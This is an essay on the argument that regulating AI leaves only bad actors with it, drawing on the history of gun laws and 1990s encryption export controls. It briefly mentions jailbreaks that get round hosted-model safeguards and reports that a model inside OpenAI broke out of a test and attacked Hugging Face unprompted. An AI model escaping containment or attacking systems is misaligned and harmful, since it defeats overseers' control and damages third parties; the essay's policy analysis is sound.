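# "If we regulate AI, only the bad guys will have AI": the argument, its history in guns and cryptography, and how far it applies to frontier AI

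## What the argument says and what has to be true for it to hold

"If we regulate AI, only the bad guys will have AI" is an argument against legal restrictions on artificial intelligence. Its proponents say that only law-abiding people would obey a restriction, so criminals and hostile governments would keep the technology while everyone else lost it. It adapts an American gun-rights slogan, "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, applied the slogan to privacy in the 1990s, and Steven Sinofsky drew on the parallel with encryption in a September 2026 newsletter post against government control of AI.

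In the AI debate, people mostly paraphrase the argument. A contributor to the trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels warned that onerous restrictions "will only result in bad actors having the advantage". In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to keep two new models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that one had to assume adversaries already had such models or slightly weaker ones, "and while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Other security executives also objected. They concluded that the order could help US adversaries more than it hurt them, the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

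"Bad actors" are the people a rule's makers want to keep away from a technology, whether criminals, terrorists or hostile states. "Defenders" use the same technology to prevent or repair harm. With those two terms the argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Bad actors ignore the rule.
2. They can get the technology anyway.
3. Law-abiding people obey the rule and go without.
4. Law-abiding people needed the technology for defence.

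Therefore the rule makes things worse.

### The trivial reading and the causal one

"If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" is true by definition if an outlaw is anyone who keeps a gun after a ban. A similar slogan would be true of any prohibition, so this reading gives no reason to reject one. *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?*, a July 1985 column in The Christian Science Monitor, makes this point with the example that if murder is outlawed, only outlaws will be murderers. The column also objects to "only", because the police would keep their guns, and to "outlawed", because gun-control groups were mostly asking for registration and wanted an outright ban only for certain small handguns.

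The murder comparison answers the slogan's wordplay but not the causal claim most people hear in it, which is that a ban would leave bad actors about as well equipped as before and their victims worse equipped. Nobody has to commit murder to be safe from murderers, but some people do want a gun to be safe from gunmen, and security teams use AI to find the software flaws that attackers with AI are looking for. The causal claim is a factual one about a particular rule and technology, so it can be true of encryption and false of nerve gas. The columnist's remark about the police applies only partly to AI. A government can keep its own access to a restricted model, but that does little to help a hospital that has to patch its own servers.

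### Getting the technology anyway

Hardly anyone disputes that bad actors ignore rules. A writer in Tech Policy Press who favours regulating openly released AI called licence terms meaningless against states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law. But a rule can work even if the people it targets don't obey it. For example, a law on banknote paper can hinder forgers if paper mills follow it.

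Rules of this sort apply to suppliers. They work best at a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that few suppliers control, because a rule on those few affects everyone downstream. They work badly where there is foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get an equivalent product from suppliers the rule doesn't cover.

With AI, much depends on how the developer distributes the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor them and cut them off. Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew, was a hosted model. In *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix 2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said that a separate, simpler program inspected each request and broke the connection if the request looked malicious. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets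 round its safeguards, but the developer can still cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter them. Lawfare gave Meta's Llama as the notable early example among advanced models. Once copies are on thousands of private machines, there is no supplier left for the law to act on.

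Besides regulating the model, governments can act on the hardware, on the companies that rent out computing power, or on the targets, by making them harder to attack. A speaker in another Lawfare conversation described people who want tight limits on release as treating the model as "the primary choke point", and thought this assumption deserved a lot of scrutiny.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, says that people denied access to AI models can still train their own or take existing ones "through blackmail, bribery, or theft". It then describes a society where only groups that have massive resources, or are willing to steal, have the most powerful AI. That group is alarming, but it is far smaller than everyone with bad intentions, which matters for the argument.

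The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors* groups China with malicious people inside the United States, as though a rule would fail against both for the same reason. But a government with its own laboratories can build what it cannot buy, while a fraudster working alone uses what is on the market. Jaya Baloo, security chief at the firm Aisle, opposes restrictions on AI models with hacking skills, but she relied on this difference when Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) asked her for the best case in their favor. She said that elite state operators already have advanced capabilities. The worry is growth in the number of people who can carry out a sophisticated attack, and limits on access can slow that growth and raise its costs. Such limits might therefore stop most newcomers even if they had no effect on an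 intelligence service.

Regulating a technology can remove at most its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

### What defenders lose

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning the same capability serves harmful and legitimate ends. The two uses are unusually hard to separate in computer security. Stamos pointed out to Hendrix that a model cannot write secure code unless it can find flaws in its own code, and a model that finds flaws is also useful to attackers. Baloo lists defensive jobs that use the same skill, from code review to incident response. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos complained that the June order set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

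The premise also requires that defenders have no good substitute, and here the argument is in some tension with itself. Stamos organised an open letter against the order. According to SC Media, the letter claimed that other American models and Kimi 2.7, an openly released Chinese model, had abilities similar to those the government was worried about. It also claimed that defenders needed AI to find flaws faster than their adversaries. If the substitutes are good enough for attackers, they ought to be good enough for many defenders.

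An employer's policy or a contract may still forbid defenders from using the substitute, which is one way to read Capdevielle's remark. Defenders may also be slower to switch. In the Help Net Security interview, Baloo described them as always short of time, people and tools, while attackers seldom have to think about procurement. She expected small firms and public bodies to suffer most because they cannot make up for a missing tool by hiring. Both points are reasonable, but the size of these obstacles varies from rule to rule.

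### Bans and other rules

The gun slogan is about outlawing. In the AI version "regulate" has taken the place of "outlaw", and most rules on AI are not bans. They differ in what a law-abiding user gives up:

| Kind of rule | What it requires | What a law-abiding user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may make, supply or hold the technology | The technology |
| Licensing | A developer or user needs permission first | Time, or everything if the regulator refuses |
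| Testing duty | The developer must assess a model before release | The time the tests take |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm afterwards | Nothing directly, though a nervous developer may withdraw a product |
| Staged access | Vetted users get the model first | Time, for those not on the list |
| Customer checks | The supplier must identify and monitor its customers | Privacy |
| Export control | A supplier needs a licence before an item goes to foreign countries or foreign persons | Nothing at home, if the supplier can tell its customers apart |

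In mid-2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for binding regulation and compared it to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Law-abiding people still have airplanes under such rules. A government can also regulate one use of a technology without regulating the technology itself. Jang notes in *We can't regulate AI* that the US Congress required "reasonable and just" railroad fares in 1887 without needing to understand steam engines.

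Opponents of regulation answer that mild rules grow into stricter ones. The 1985 columnist saw behind the gun slogan a fear that permit requirements would lead to bans. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed, Kevin Xu and a co-author group regulation with a ban, worrying that the government might "regulate or even ban" open models. They also predict that limits adopted because of China would push other countries towards Chinese models.

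The June order gives this fear some support. It was formally an export control that applied to foreign nationals, but it became a temporary ban because Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by cutting off everyone. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent security risk but had found only one tool available, "an export control tool". An executive order that same month had rejected mandatory licensing of AI models. Rivera (2026) approves of that decision in *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*, but the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* infers that the government has disclaimed the power to vet models before release while keeping the means to pull them from the market. Whether the argument applies to a rule therefore depends less on the rule's name than on who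 ends up without the technology and for how long.

The objections change when the proposal is to check customers rather than ban AI. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that regulators could not separate risky security work from the routine kind, and that heavier penalties and better-funded enforcement should be tried before customer checks. It accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems. Its objections are about cost and accuracy, and would apply even if every criminal obeyed the rules.

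### A small model

Some arithmetic, invented for illustration and measuring nothing, shows how the premises combine. Suppose that over a year attackers would cause harm *A*, that defenders prevent an amount *D* of it, and that lawful developers' own accidents cause harm *C*. A rule cuts these by the fractions *a*, *d* and *c*. The change in total harm is

*dD − aA − cC*

and a positive result means that the rule made things worse. Baloo's own test for policymakers is close to this in words: "Does the aggregate defensive benefit outweigh the offensive advantage?"

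Let *A* be 100, *D* 60 and *C*, for now, zero, so 40 units of harm get through. If the rule cuts attackers' capacity by 5% and defenders' by 50%, the change is 0.50 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = +25, and the argument holds. If it cuts attackers' capacity by 60% and defenders' by 20%, the change is 0.20 × 60 − 0.60 × 100 = −48, and the argument fails.

The −48 cannot be right, since only 40 units were getting through before the rule. The formula treats the defenders' work as a fixed quantity, but they cannot stop attacks that nobody makes. If they instead stop a share of whatever attackers attempt, 60% before the rule and 48% after it, harm falls from 40 to about 21, a change of −19. The +25 of the other example becomes +26.5. Both changes keep their signs, but the two formulas can differ in sign when *a* and *d* are close together, so the model is useful only when they are far apart. For example, a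 rule that cuts attackers' and defenders' work by 20% each lowers harm by 8 on the simple formula and raises it by almost 2 on the amended one.

The fraction *a* is also an average over very different attackers. Suppose a rule prevents half the harm from newcomers and none of the harm from states, but makes defenders 20% less effective. If states account for 80 of the 100 units of harm, *a* is 10% and harm rises by 2. If newcomers account for 80, *a* is 40% and harm falls by 28. So two people who agree about how the rule works can still disagree about whether it reduces harm, because they have different attackers in mind.

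The slogan leaves out *C*, the damage done by people who obey the rule. Leicht recounts in *Locked Down* that in 2026 a model inside OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone instructing it to. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. If *C* is 20 and the rule halves it, each result drops by 10. The +25 becomes +15, and the −48 becomes −58, or −29 with the amended formula. The argument still holds in the first example. Halving accidents would cancel the damage to defence only if accidents reached 50 units, more than the 40 that attackers get past the defenders.

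### Delay

The model leaves out any loss of speech, privacy and useful products that a rule causes, and any power the rule concentrates in the companies that keep access. Its largest omission is time, because many restrictions only delay access. Leicht expects that, without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the dangers of today's frontier models (the most capable general models of their time). The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. The signatories of Stamos's letter say Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American models.

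The value of a rule that slows attackers by some months depends on what defenders do in that time. In its August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI describes a limited "defenders' window" and asks governments to expand trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders capable models early. If hospitals and water utilities repair their systems during the delay, attackers will have less to exploit when they get such models, and the benefit will outlast the rule. If the rule also keeps the models from defenders, the same flaws may remain when the delay ends. Baloo believes this happened with the American encryption controls of the 1990s, which she says "primarily delayed defenders".

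We need to answer four questions about any actual rule. Could the restricted party get the technology elsewhere? Was there a chokepoint? What did defenders lose? What happened after people had time to evade the rule or adapt to it?

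## Guns: the origin of the slogan and the evidence on gun laws

By the end of 1967 Americans could buy a bumper sticker that read "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them." On 21 December the Tonawanda News, a local paper in New York State, mentioned that a reader had called to ask where to get one. *Slogan* (O'Toole, 2013) reported this find to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and nobody there offered an older one. The Oneonta Star described a poster with the more familiar "If guns are outlawed" on 23 February 1968. *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* (Popik) lists several more examples from that year, including a newspaper advertisement in Oregon against new federal gun legislation.

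People used the slogan against rules milder than a ban almost from the beginning. Two of the early examples were protests against registration. The Oneonta poster opposed a plan to make New York's gun owners register their weapons, and an Associated Press reporter noticed the stickers in San Francisco while covering the slow start of a registration law there.

*Slogan* (Berson, 2013), a reply on the same mailing list, quotes another contributor, Jonathan Lighter, who thought the phrase became popular after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy in 1968. It may have become popular then, but the first two printed examples are older than both murders. Parodies appeared later. *When marriage is outlawed, only outlaws will have in-laws* (Popik) cites a Seattle newspaper that printed the parody in its title in 1979.

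### The Gun Control Act of 1968

The law that Congress passed that autumn also left guns legal. It required anyone in the business of selling them to have a federal licence. *Scattershot* (2022) recounts that it also banned gun sales to convicted criminals, drug addicts and people "deemed" mentally defective, and made violations a crime. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) describes the aim of the federal rules as keeping guns from a high-risk minority, mainly young people and adults with serious criminal records, while preserving easy access for everyone else. The bad actors in this case are that minority, and the defenders are people who keep a gun for protection.

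One problem before Congress was that buyers could get around their own state's gun laws by shopping in another state. At a Senate hearing in 1967, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, testified that people who wanted a cheap pistol went down to Toledo, Ohio, and bought one. A Senate report the next year added that buyers there only had to give a name and address. *A Great American Gun Myth* (Behrens and Blocher, 2024) reproduces both passages. Michigan could not regulate shops in Ohio, so the federal Act barred dealers from selling handguns to residents of other states.

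The National Rifle Association (NRA), now the best-known opponent of gun control, helped draft federal gun laws in the 1930s, according to TIME. Morgan writes that it still worked with the government for stricter rules in the 1960s. *We Must All Know The NRA's Story Of Freedom* (2019), published in the NRA's magazine America's 1st Freedom, takes a more critical view of that decade's rules. It objects that the 1968 Act made even an accidental violation a federal felony, a burden on law-abiding owners that the slogan leaves out.

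### Beccaria's version

The argument is two centuries older than the sticker. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria gives laws against wearing arms as an example of a false idea of utility, like depriving people of fire because it burns. He argues that a man with the courage to break the most sacred laws will hardly respect a minor one that is easy to break, so the law disarms only people who were not going to commit a serious crime. He adds that it encourages murder, because "it requires less courage to attack unarmed than armed persons". He objects separately that it takes away personal liberty and burdens the innocent.

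Thomas Jefferson copied the passage in Italian into the notebook where he kept extracts from his legal reading. His only comment was "False idee di utilità". Later writers have credited the words to Jefferson, a mistake that Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms...(Spurious Quotation)* corrects.

Beccaria gives no evidence that such laws increased murders. He reasons from the character of the murderer. His example of carrying weapons also favours his conclusion, because a person can carry a hidden weapon without anyone's help. Buying a weapon requires a seller, who may risk losing a licence by making an illegal sale.

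### Where offenders get their guns

The fullest figures on how American criminals get guns come from prisoners. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, report a survey for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in which interviewers spoke to 24,848 prisoners at 364 prisons during 2016. About 21% said they had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Those who also said where it came from gave these answers, and some gave more than one:

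| Source of the gun | Share of prisoners who had one |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43% |
| Family, friends or a gift | 25% |
| Shops and other retail sources | 10% |
| of which gun shows | 0.8% |
| Theft by the prisoner | 6% |
| Other, including guns found at the scene | 17% |

Athlon Outdoors' *Department of Justice Study Shows Most Criminals Don't Get Guns Legally* cites these results in support of the gun-rights side, saying that most criminals steal their guns or buy them on the black market. The two categories add up to just under half, and theft is a small part of that, although thieves no doubt supplied some of the guns that others bought on the street. The magazine's claim about gun shows is better supported.

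The low retail share is hard to interpret. Background checks may be turning prohibited buyers away from shops, but the share would also be low if criminals preferred to leave no record. The survey is also limited because it relies on what prisoners chose to tell an interviewer and covers only offenders who got caught, and about 30% of the eligible people selected did not take part.

Where prisoners got their guns varied by offense in a way that fits the idea of a filter. Robbery and homicide prisoners were equally likely to have had a gun (about 43.5%), but roughly one in seven of the armed homicide prisoners had got it from a retail source, compared with about one in 24 of the armed robbers. One plausible reason is that many killers had no record when they bought the gun. Cook and colleagues point out that some legal owners become criminals later.

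Prisoners could describe only the last step in a gun's history. Most crime guns in the United States start with a lawful sale by a licensed dealer. Cook and colleagues describe several ways these guns then leave the legal market. By their estimate from the 1990s, thieves took more than 500,000 guns a year, and private owners, who need no federal licence for an occasional sale, made 2 to 3 million sales. Some buyers also made "straw purchases" for people who could not pass a background check. In the Chicago neighbourhoods Cook and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the guns that police confiscated and federal authorities managed to trace had first been sold less than three years earlier.

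This makes the licensed dealer an imperfect point of control. A rule on dealers affects guns that criminals will later get from somebody else, but not the guns already in private hands. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) put the number of those at between 265 million and 393 million.

### Chicago's underground market

Cook and colleagues quote a New York Times article in which a Chicago gang member compared buying a gun to ordering fries and a Coke at a drive-through window. They investigated whether it was that easy. Chicago had banned handguns in 1982, except those already registered, and had almost no legal gun shops. (The Supreme Court ended such city bans in 2008 and 2010.) If prohibition made no difference to criminals, they should have been able to buy guns quickly at close to the legal price.

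Sudhir Venkatesh, one of the team, interviewed several hundred people in two poor neighbourhoods on the South Side, including gang members, thieves, sex workers, gun suppliers and the brokers who introduced buyers to sellers. The group then compared his findings with gun traces and a federal survey of people under arrest in 22 cities.

Young gun owners outside the gangs said they had paid $250 to $400, mostly for low-quality pistols that cost $50 to $100 on legal websites. Brokers charged a fee of $30 to $50 and said that 30–40% of their attempted deals failed. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a place to meet, or the broker suspected that the customer was a police officer. Only one of 17 regular thieves said it would take less than a week to find a gun. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money bought 500 rounds legally.

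Cook and colleagues' explanation is that the market was both illegal and "thin", with few buyers and sellers. They estimate at most about 1,400 gun sales a year in an area of 48,000 people, compared with at least 200,000 sales of cocaine. An illegal product can still be easy to find, as drugs are on street corners. But its sellers cannot advertise, so when there are very few of them, buyers have to search by word of mouth. Drug gangs could have sold guns but mostly didn't, because a member carrying a gun drew police attention to the gang and put its far larger drug profits at risk. Gang leaders rationed guns among junior members, and some young men joined or stayed because the gang was their only way to get a gun.

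Criminals therefore had trouble getting guns, but the handgun ban may deserve little of the credit. The paper estimates gun ownership from the share of suicides involving a gun, which tracks survey figures well. After the ban, this share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which Chicago dominates, but by 8.8 points in the surrounding counties. The paper concludes that the ban did not reduce ownership, and attributes the scarcity mainly to police pressure and to a low rate of ownership that predated the ban. It leaves open the possibility that the ban helped in other ways, such as by keeping dealers out of high-crime areas.

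In Cook County, where guns were scarce, the share of homicides and robberies involving guns was about 6 percentage points lower than in other large counties, after allowing for population, race, urbanisation and burglary rates. Across those counties, higher gun ownership went with more gun use in homicide, and changes in the two over time were also related, though more weakly. The authors call this suggestive, because places with fewer guns differ in other ways. The interviews also came from a convenience sample, and the most dangerous offenders may have had better connections than most. This is still strong evidence against the premise that criminals will get guns anyway, if "anyway" means promptly and at no extra cost, because many of them would have had to wait, overpay or do without.

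### Permits, background checks and buybacks

A permit-to-purchase law requires a buyer to get a licence, usually from the police, before buying a handgun. Some of these laws also cover private sales, which don't go through a dealer. Connecticut adopted a permit-to-purchase law in 1995. In a 2015 paper in the American Journal of Public Health, Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its homicide trend before the law. They estimated that the law cut gun homicides by 40% in its first ten years, and found no similar fall in homicides by other means.

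Critics replied that the synthetic state was mostly Rhode Island, so unusual years there could produce much of the result. In 2020, in the same journal, Alexander McCourt and colleagues extended the comparison to 2017, and the estimated drop for Connecticut shrank to 28%. They also examined Missouri, which repealed its permit law in 2007, and estimated a 47% rise in gun homicides. The evidence is stronger because the two states moved in opposite directions after opposite changes in the law, but it is still limited to two states.

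The evidence on ordinary background checks is weaker. The Brady Act of 1993 required dealers, but not private sellers, to check buyers in states that did not already require it. In 2000 Ludwig and Cook compared 32 such states with the 18 that already had checks and found no detectable difference in homicide trends afterwards, though gun suicides fell among people over 55. If the new checks also made it harder to traffic guns into the other 18 states, homicides could have fallen in both groups, and the comparison would have missed that effect.

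The research organisation RAND reviews this literature and grades the strength of the evidence as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, so a low grade does not mean that a law fails. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* (RAND, 2020) found limited evidence that licensing reduces suicides. The review's fifth and last scheduled edition covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and RAND (2026) reports increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws "may reduce total and firearm homicides".

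Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, dismisses the review because a foundation that he calls anti-gun has paid for it since 2018. Before that, RAND paid for the work itself. NRA-ILA (2018), the NRA's lobbying arm, cited the first edition to argue that most popular gun-control proposals had no proven effect on violent crime. But it also concluded from that edition that dealer background checks and better mental-health records could reduce violent crime and homicide. This is a concession from the slogan's own side, since neither step would work if every dangerous person could easily buy a gun elsewhere.

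National buybacks come closer to the outright prohibition that the slogan describes. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the national stock. In a 2010 study, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found that gun suicides fell further in states where the government had bought more guns per head. They estimated the overall drop at almost 80%. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less precise.

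The main criticism is that gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the reform. Simon Chapman and colleagues found in 2016 that the decline sped up afterward, but deaths by other means also began to fall faster, and they did not claim that the law caused the change. Homicide did not rise after hundreds of thousands of owners gave up their weapons, which matters for the slogan. But Australia is only one country, with no land border and far fewer handguns than the United States.

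### Guns as a defence

Gun owners do use their weapons to stop crimes, but researchers dispute how often. In 1995 the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz published a telephone survey of about 5,000 American adults, of whom 1.3% said they had used a gun in self-defence in the past year. Scaled up to the population, this gave as many as 2.5 million defensive uses a year. The government's National Crime Victimization Survey implies roughly 60,000 to 100,000.

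David Hemenway, a public-health researcher at Harvard, argued that a survey will nearly always exaggerate something as rare as defensive gun use. If the true share is 0.1% and 1.2% of everyone else misdates or invents an incident, the survey will report 1.3%, thirteen times the true figure. Genuine users who fail to report an incident cannot offset this error, because there are so few of them. Kleck has answered that the government survey undercounts. Its interviewers ask about self-defence only after a respondent has reported a crime, they never ask directly about guns, and people may not want to tell a federal interviewer about a gun they were carrying illegally. Both criticisms seem sound, so the true number lies somewhere in a very wide range.

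Even an exact count would not show what defenders lose under a given law. A permit rule makes an eligible buyer wait, while a ban may leave the same person without a legal handgun. Residents of the neighbourhoods Venkatesh studied had more reason than most Americans to want a handgun, since the homicide rate there was about six times the national rate, but they could not lawfully buy one under Chicago's ban. If ownership didn't fall, as Cook and colleagues found, the ban disarmed few law-abiding people either, though it may have exposed those who kept a gun to legal risk.

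Beccaria's claim that armed citizens deter murderers can also be tested. Many American states have passed "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets set criteria. If he is right, violence should fall where these laws pass. The Trace (2023) reports that RAND found supportive evidence, its top grade, that these laws increase violence, and that "stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using force, do too. These findings are about loosening gun laws, and disarming a city's residents would not necessarily reduce violence. But they make it hard to assume that the defensive benefit of more guns outweighs the harm.

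### Ghost guns and printable files

The rules on dealers all depend on people having to buy finished guns from somebody. A "ghost gun" is a home-made gun with no serial number, often built from a kit. For years companies sold kits in which the frame or receiver, the part that the law treats as the gun, still needed a few holes or cuts. The companies argued that this unfinished part was not yet a firearm, so they needed no licence and their customers needed no background check.

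In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the agency that licenses gun dealers, issued a rule that many such kits counted as firearms under the 1968 Act. Manufacturers and gun owners sued. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch noted in the majority opinion that someone new to one kit had built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. The Court left room for later challenges over particular products.

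Police sent the bureau about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. Part of the increase comes from police learning to recognise and report them. The number grew by roughly a third between 2021 and 2022, but by only about 7% the year after the rule took effect in August 2022. We would expect such a slowdown if the kit sellers had been a chokepoint, but a single year's figures are not enough to establish that the rule caused it.

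People who print a gun don't need a kit seller either. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by Cody Wilson, published files online for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make mostly on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told it to take the files down, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them might amount to exporting arms without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and copied them to file-sharing sites.

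Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the files were protected speech. The courts declined to let it republish them while the case went on. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states led by Washington persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the agreement. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, and an appeals court let the transfer go ahead in 2021. The new rules still require a licence to post files online if they are ready to run on a printer or milling machine.

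A printed pistol still needs ammunition, which was harder to get than guns in Chicago. Prisoners interviewed in research for the British Home Office said the same was true in England. No such shortage limited the spread of the design files. The State Department could order one organisation to stop distributing the files for the Liberator, but it could not recover the copies already in circulation.

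## Export controls on encryption in the United States, 1976–2000

In 2013 the State Department used arms-export rules to tell Defense Distributed to take down its gun files. It had applied the same rules to encryption software in the 1990s, when a programmer who put a strong cipher on the internet risked prosecution as an unlicensed arms exporter. Sinofsky and Baloo both use the encryption episode to argue against restrictions on AI, and it is probably the best example their side has.

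The bad actors were mainly foreign governments whose messages American intelligence wanted to read, though officials later emphasized terrorists and criminals more. The defenders were the companies and individuals who encrypted data to protect it from spies and thieves.

### Keys, bits and the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can understand it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains. On a computer, the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until a readable message appears.

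A 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) says that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. If that means trying every key, the computer tested about 400,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key of a 56-bit cipher would take about 5,500 years. For a 128-bit cipher, a billion computers, each a billion times faster, would need about 26 million years.

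Attackers could use many computers at once. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then a 40-bit cipher would stop a nosy colleague, but not a determined business rival, let alone an intelligence agency.

The United States treated ciphers as munitions because governments were almost the only buyers after the Second World War. The State Department decided which products belonged on its Munitions List, and it took advice on cryptography from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. A company exporting a listed product needed a separate licence for each sale, had to name the final customer, and could wait months for approval.

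The Commerce Department ran a milder system for dual-use goods such as trucks and civilian aircraft, and its officials had to consider whether a product was available abroad. The munitions law had no such test, so officials applying it could refuse an export they thought militarily unwise even if the buyer would still get the product. In effect, this made the second premise of the slogan's argument irrelevant to their decisions.

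Officials first tried to separate civilian ciphers from military ones by strength, as a gun law might separate rifles from artillery by calibre. Diffie and Landau argue that this could never work well, because a cipher strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

### Public-key cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Until then, people had to exchange a key in advance by some safe route. The following spring Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman at MIT invented a system called RSA. Garfinkel explains in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* that each user has a public key, which locks messages, and a secret key, which unlocks them. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to send a message that only the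 owner of the secret key can read.

The NSA no longer had a near monopoly on cryptography. It hoped for the kind of control the government claimed over nuclear research, where some information counts as secret as soon as someone thinks of it. The agency expected an academic committee to support legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors could voluntarily show their papers to the NSA.

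The government could still influence what companies sold. Federal officials told Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, that his technology threatened national security, and they barred him from selling his best products abroad, though not at home. In 1992 his company, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed on faster approval for exports that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits.

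The export rules also limited the encryption Americans used to some extent, although no law restricted what they could use in their own country and nobody made a serious attempt to pass one. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for the home market would have been expensive to build, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the inferior one. Many companies therefore sold one weak version to everybody.

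### PGP and Zimmermann's slogan

In 1991 a crime bill in the US Senate included a statement that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The statement would not have been binding, but Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, feared a ban and hurried to finish an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Zimmermann (2021) recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he sent the program to a couple of friends and that it went onto the internet on 6 June.

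That version was not very secure, because one of its ciphers was a poor one that Zimmermann had designed himself. But he had released the program's source code, the text that programmers write and can read, and volunteers in several countries spent a year improving it. PGP 2.0, released in September 1992, replaced Zimmermann's cipher with a sound 128-bit one from Switzerland. Because foreigners had helped write the program, an American export rule could do little to keep it from them.

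The 1999 revision of Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP* contains the adapted gun slogan: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He was arguing against a ban on using cryptography inside the United States, which never came; the rules in force covered exports. His strategy for preventing a ban was to have millions of people use encryption while it was legal, so that the government would find it hard to make them all criminals. The New York gun owners who put up their poster against registration in 1968 had also been protesting against something worse than registration.

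In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the arms-export law by letting PGP spread overseas. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, thought PGP's "forbidden" flavour had made it more popular. But in 1994 he left one contributor, Hal Finney, out of his acknowledgements because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors.

The book consisted of PGP's source code. MIT Press printed it in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, so anyone with a copy could turn the pages back into a working program. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that people could find in a library. The State Department had recently allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code, though it refused permission for a disk with the same code.

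The government never challenged the PGP book, and early in 1996 it dropped the investigation without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the book influenced the decision. The following year, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and released the program there.

For a time a patent restrained Americans more than the export law did. MIT's patent on RSA applied only in the United States, and the company that licensed it wrote to universities and online services demanding that they remove PGP. Zimmermann promised to stop distributing the program himself. MIT solved the problem by having him replace his RSA code with a free version from the patent's licensee.

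### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Most researchers who wanted to publish encryption software ignored the export law, according to Diffie and Landau. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued instead. In 1995 he asked a federal court to let him publish the source code of a cipher he had written, arguing that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech.

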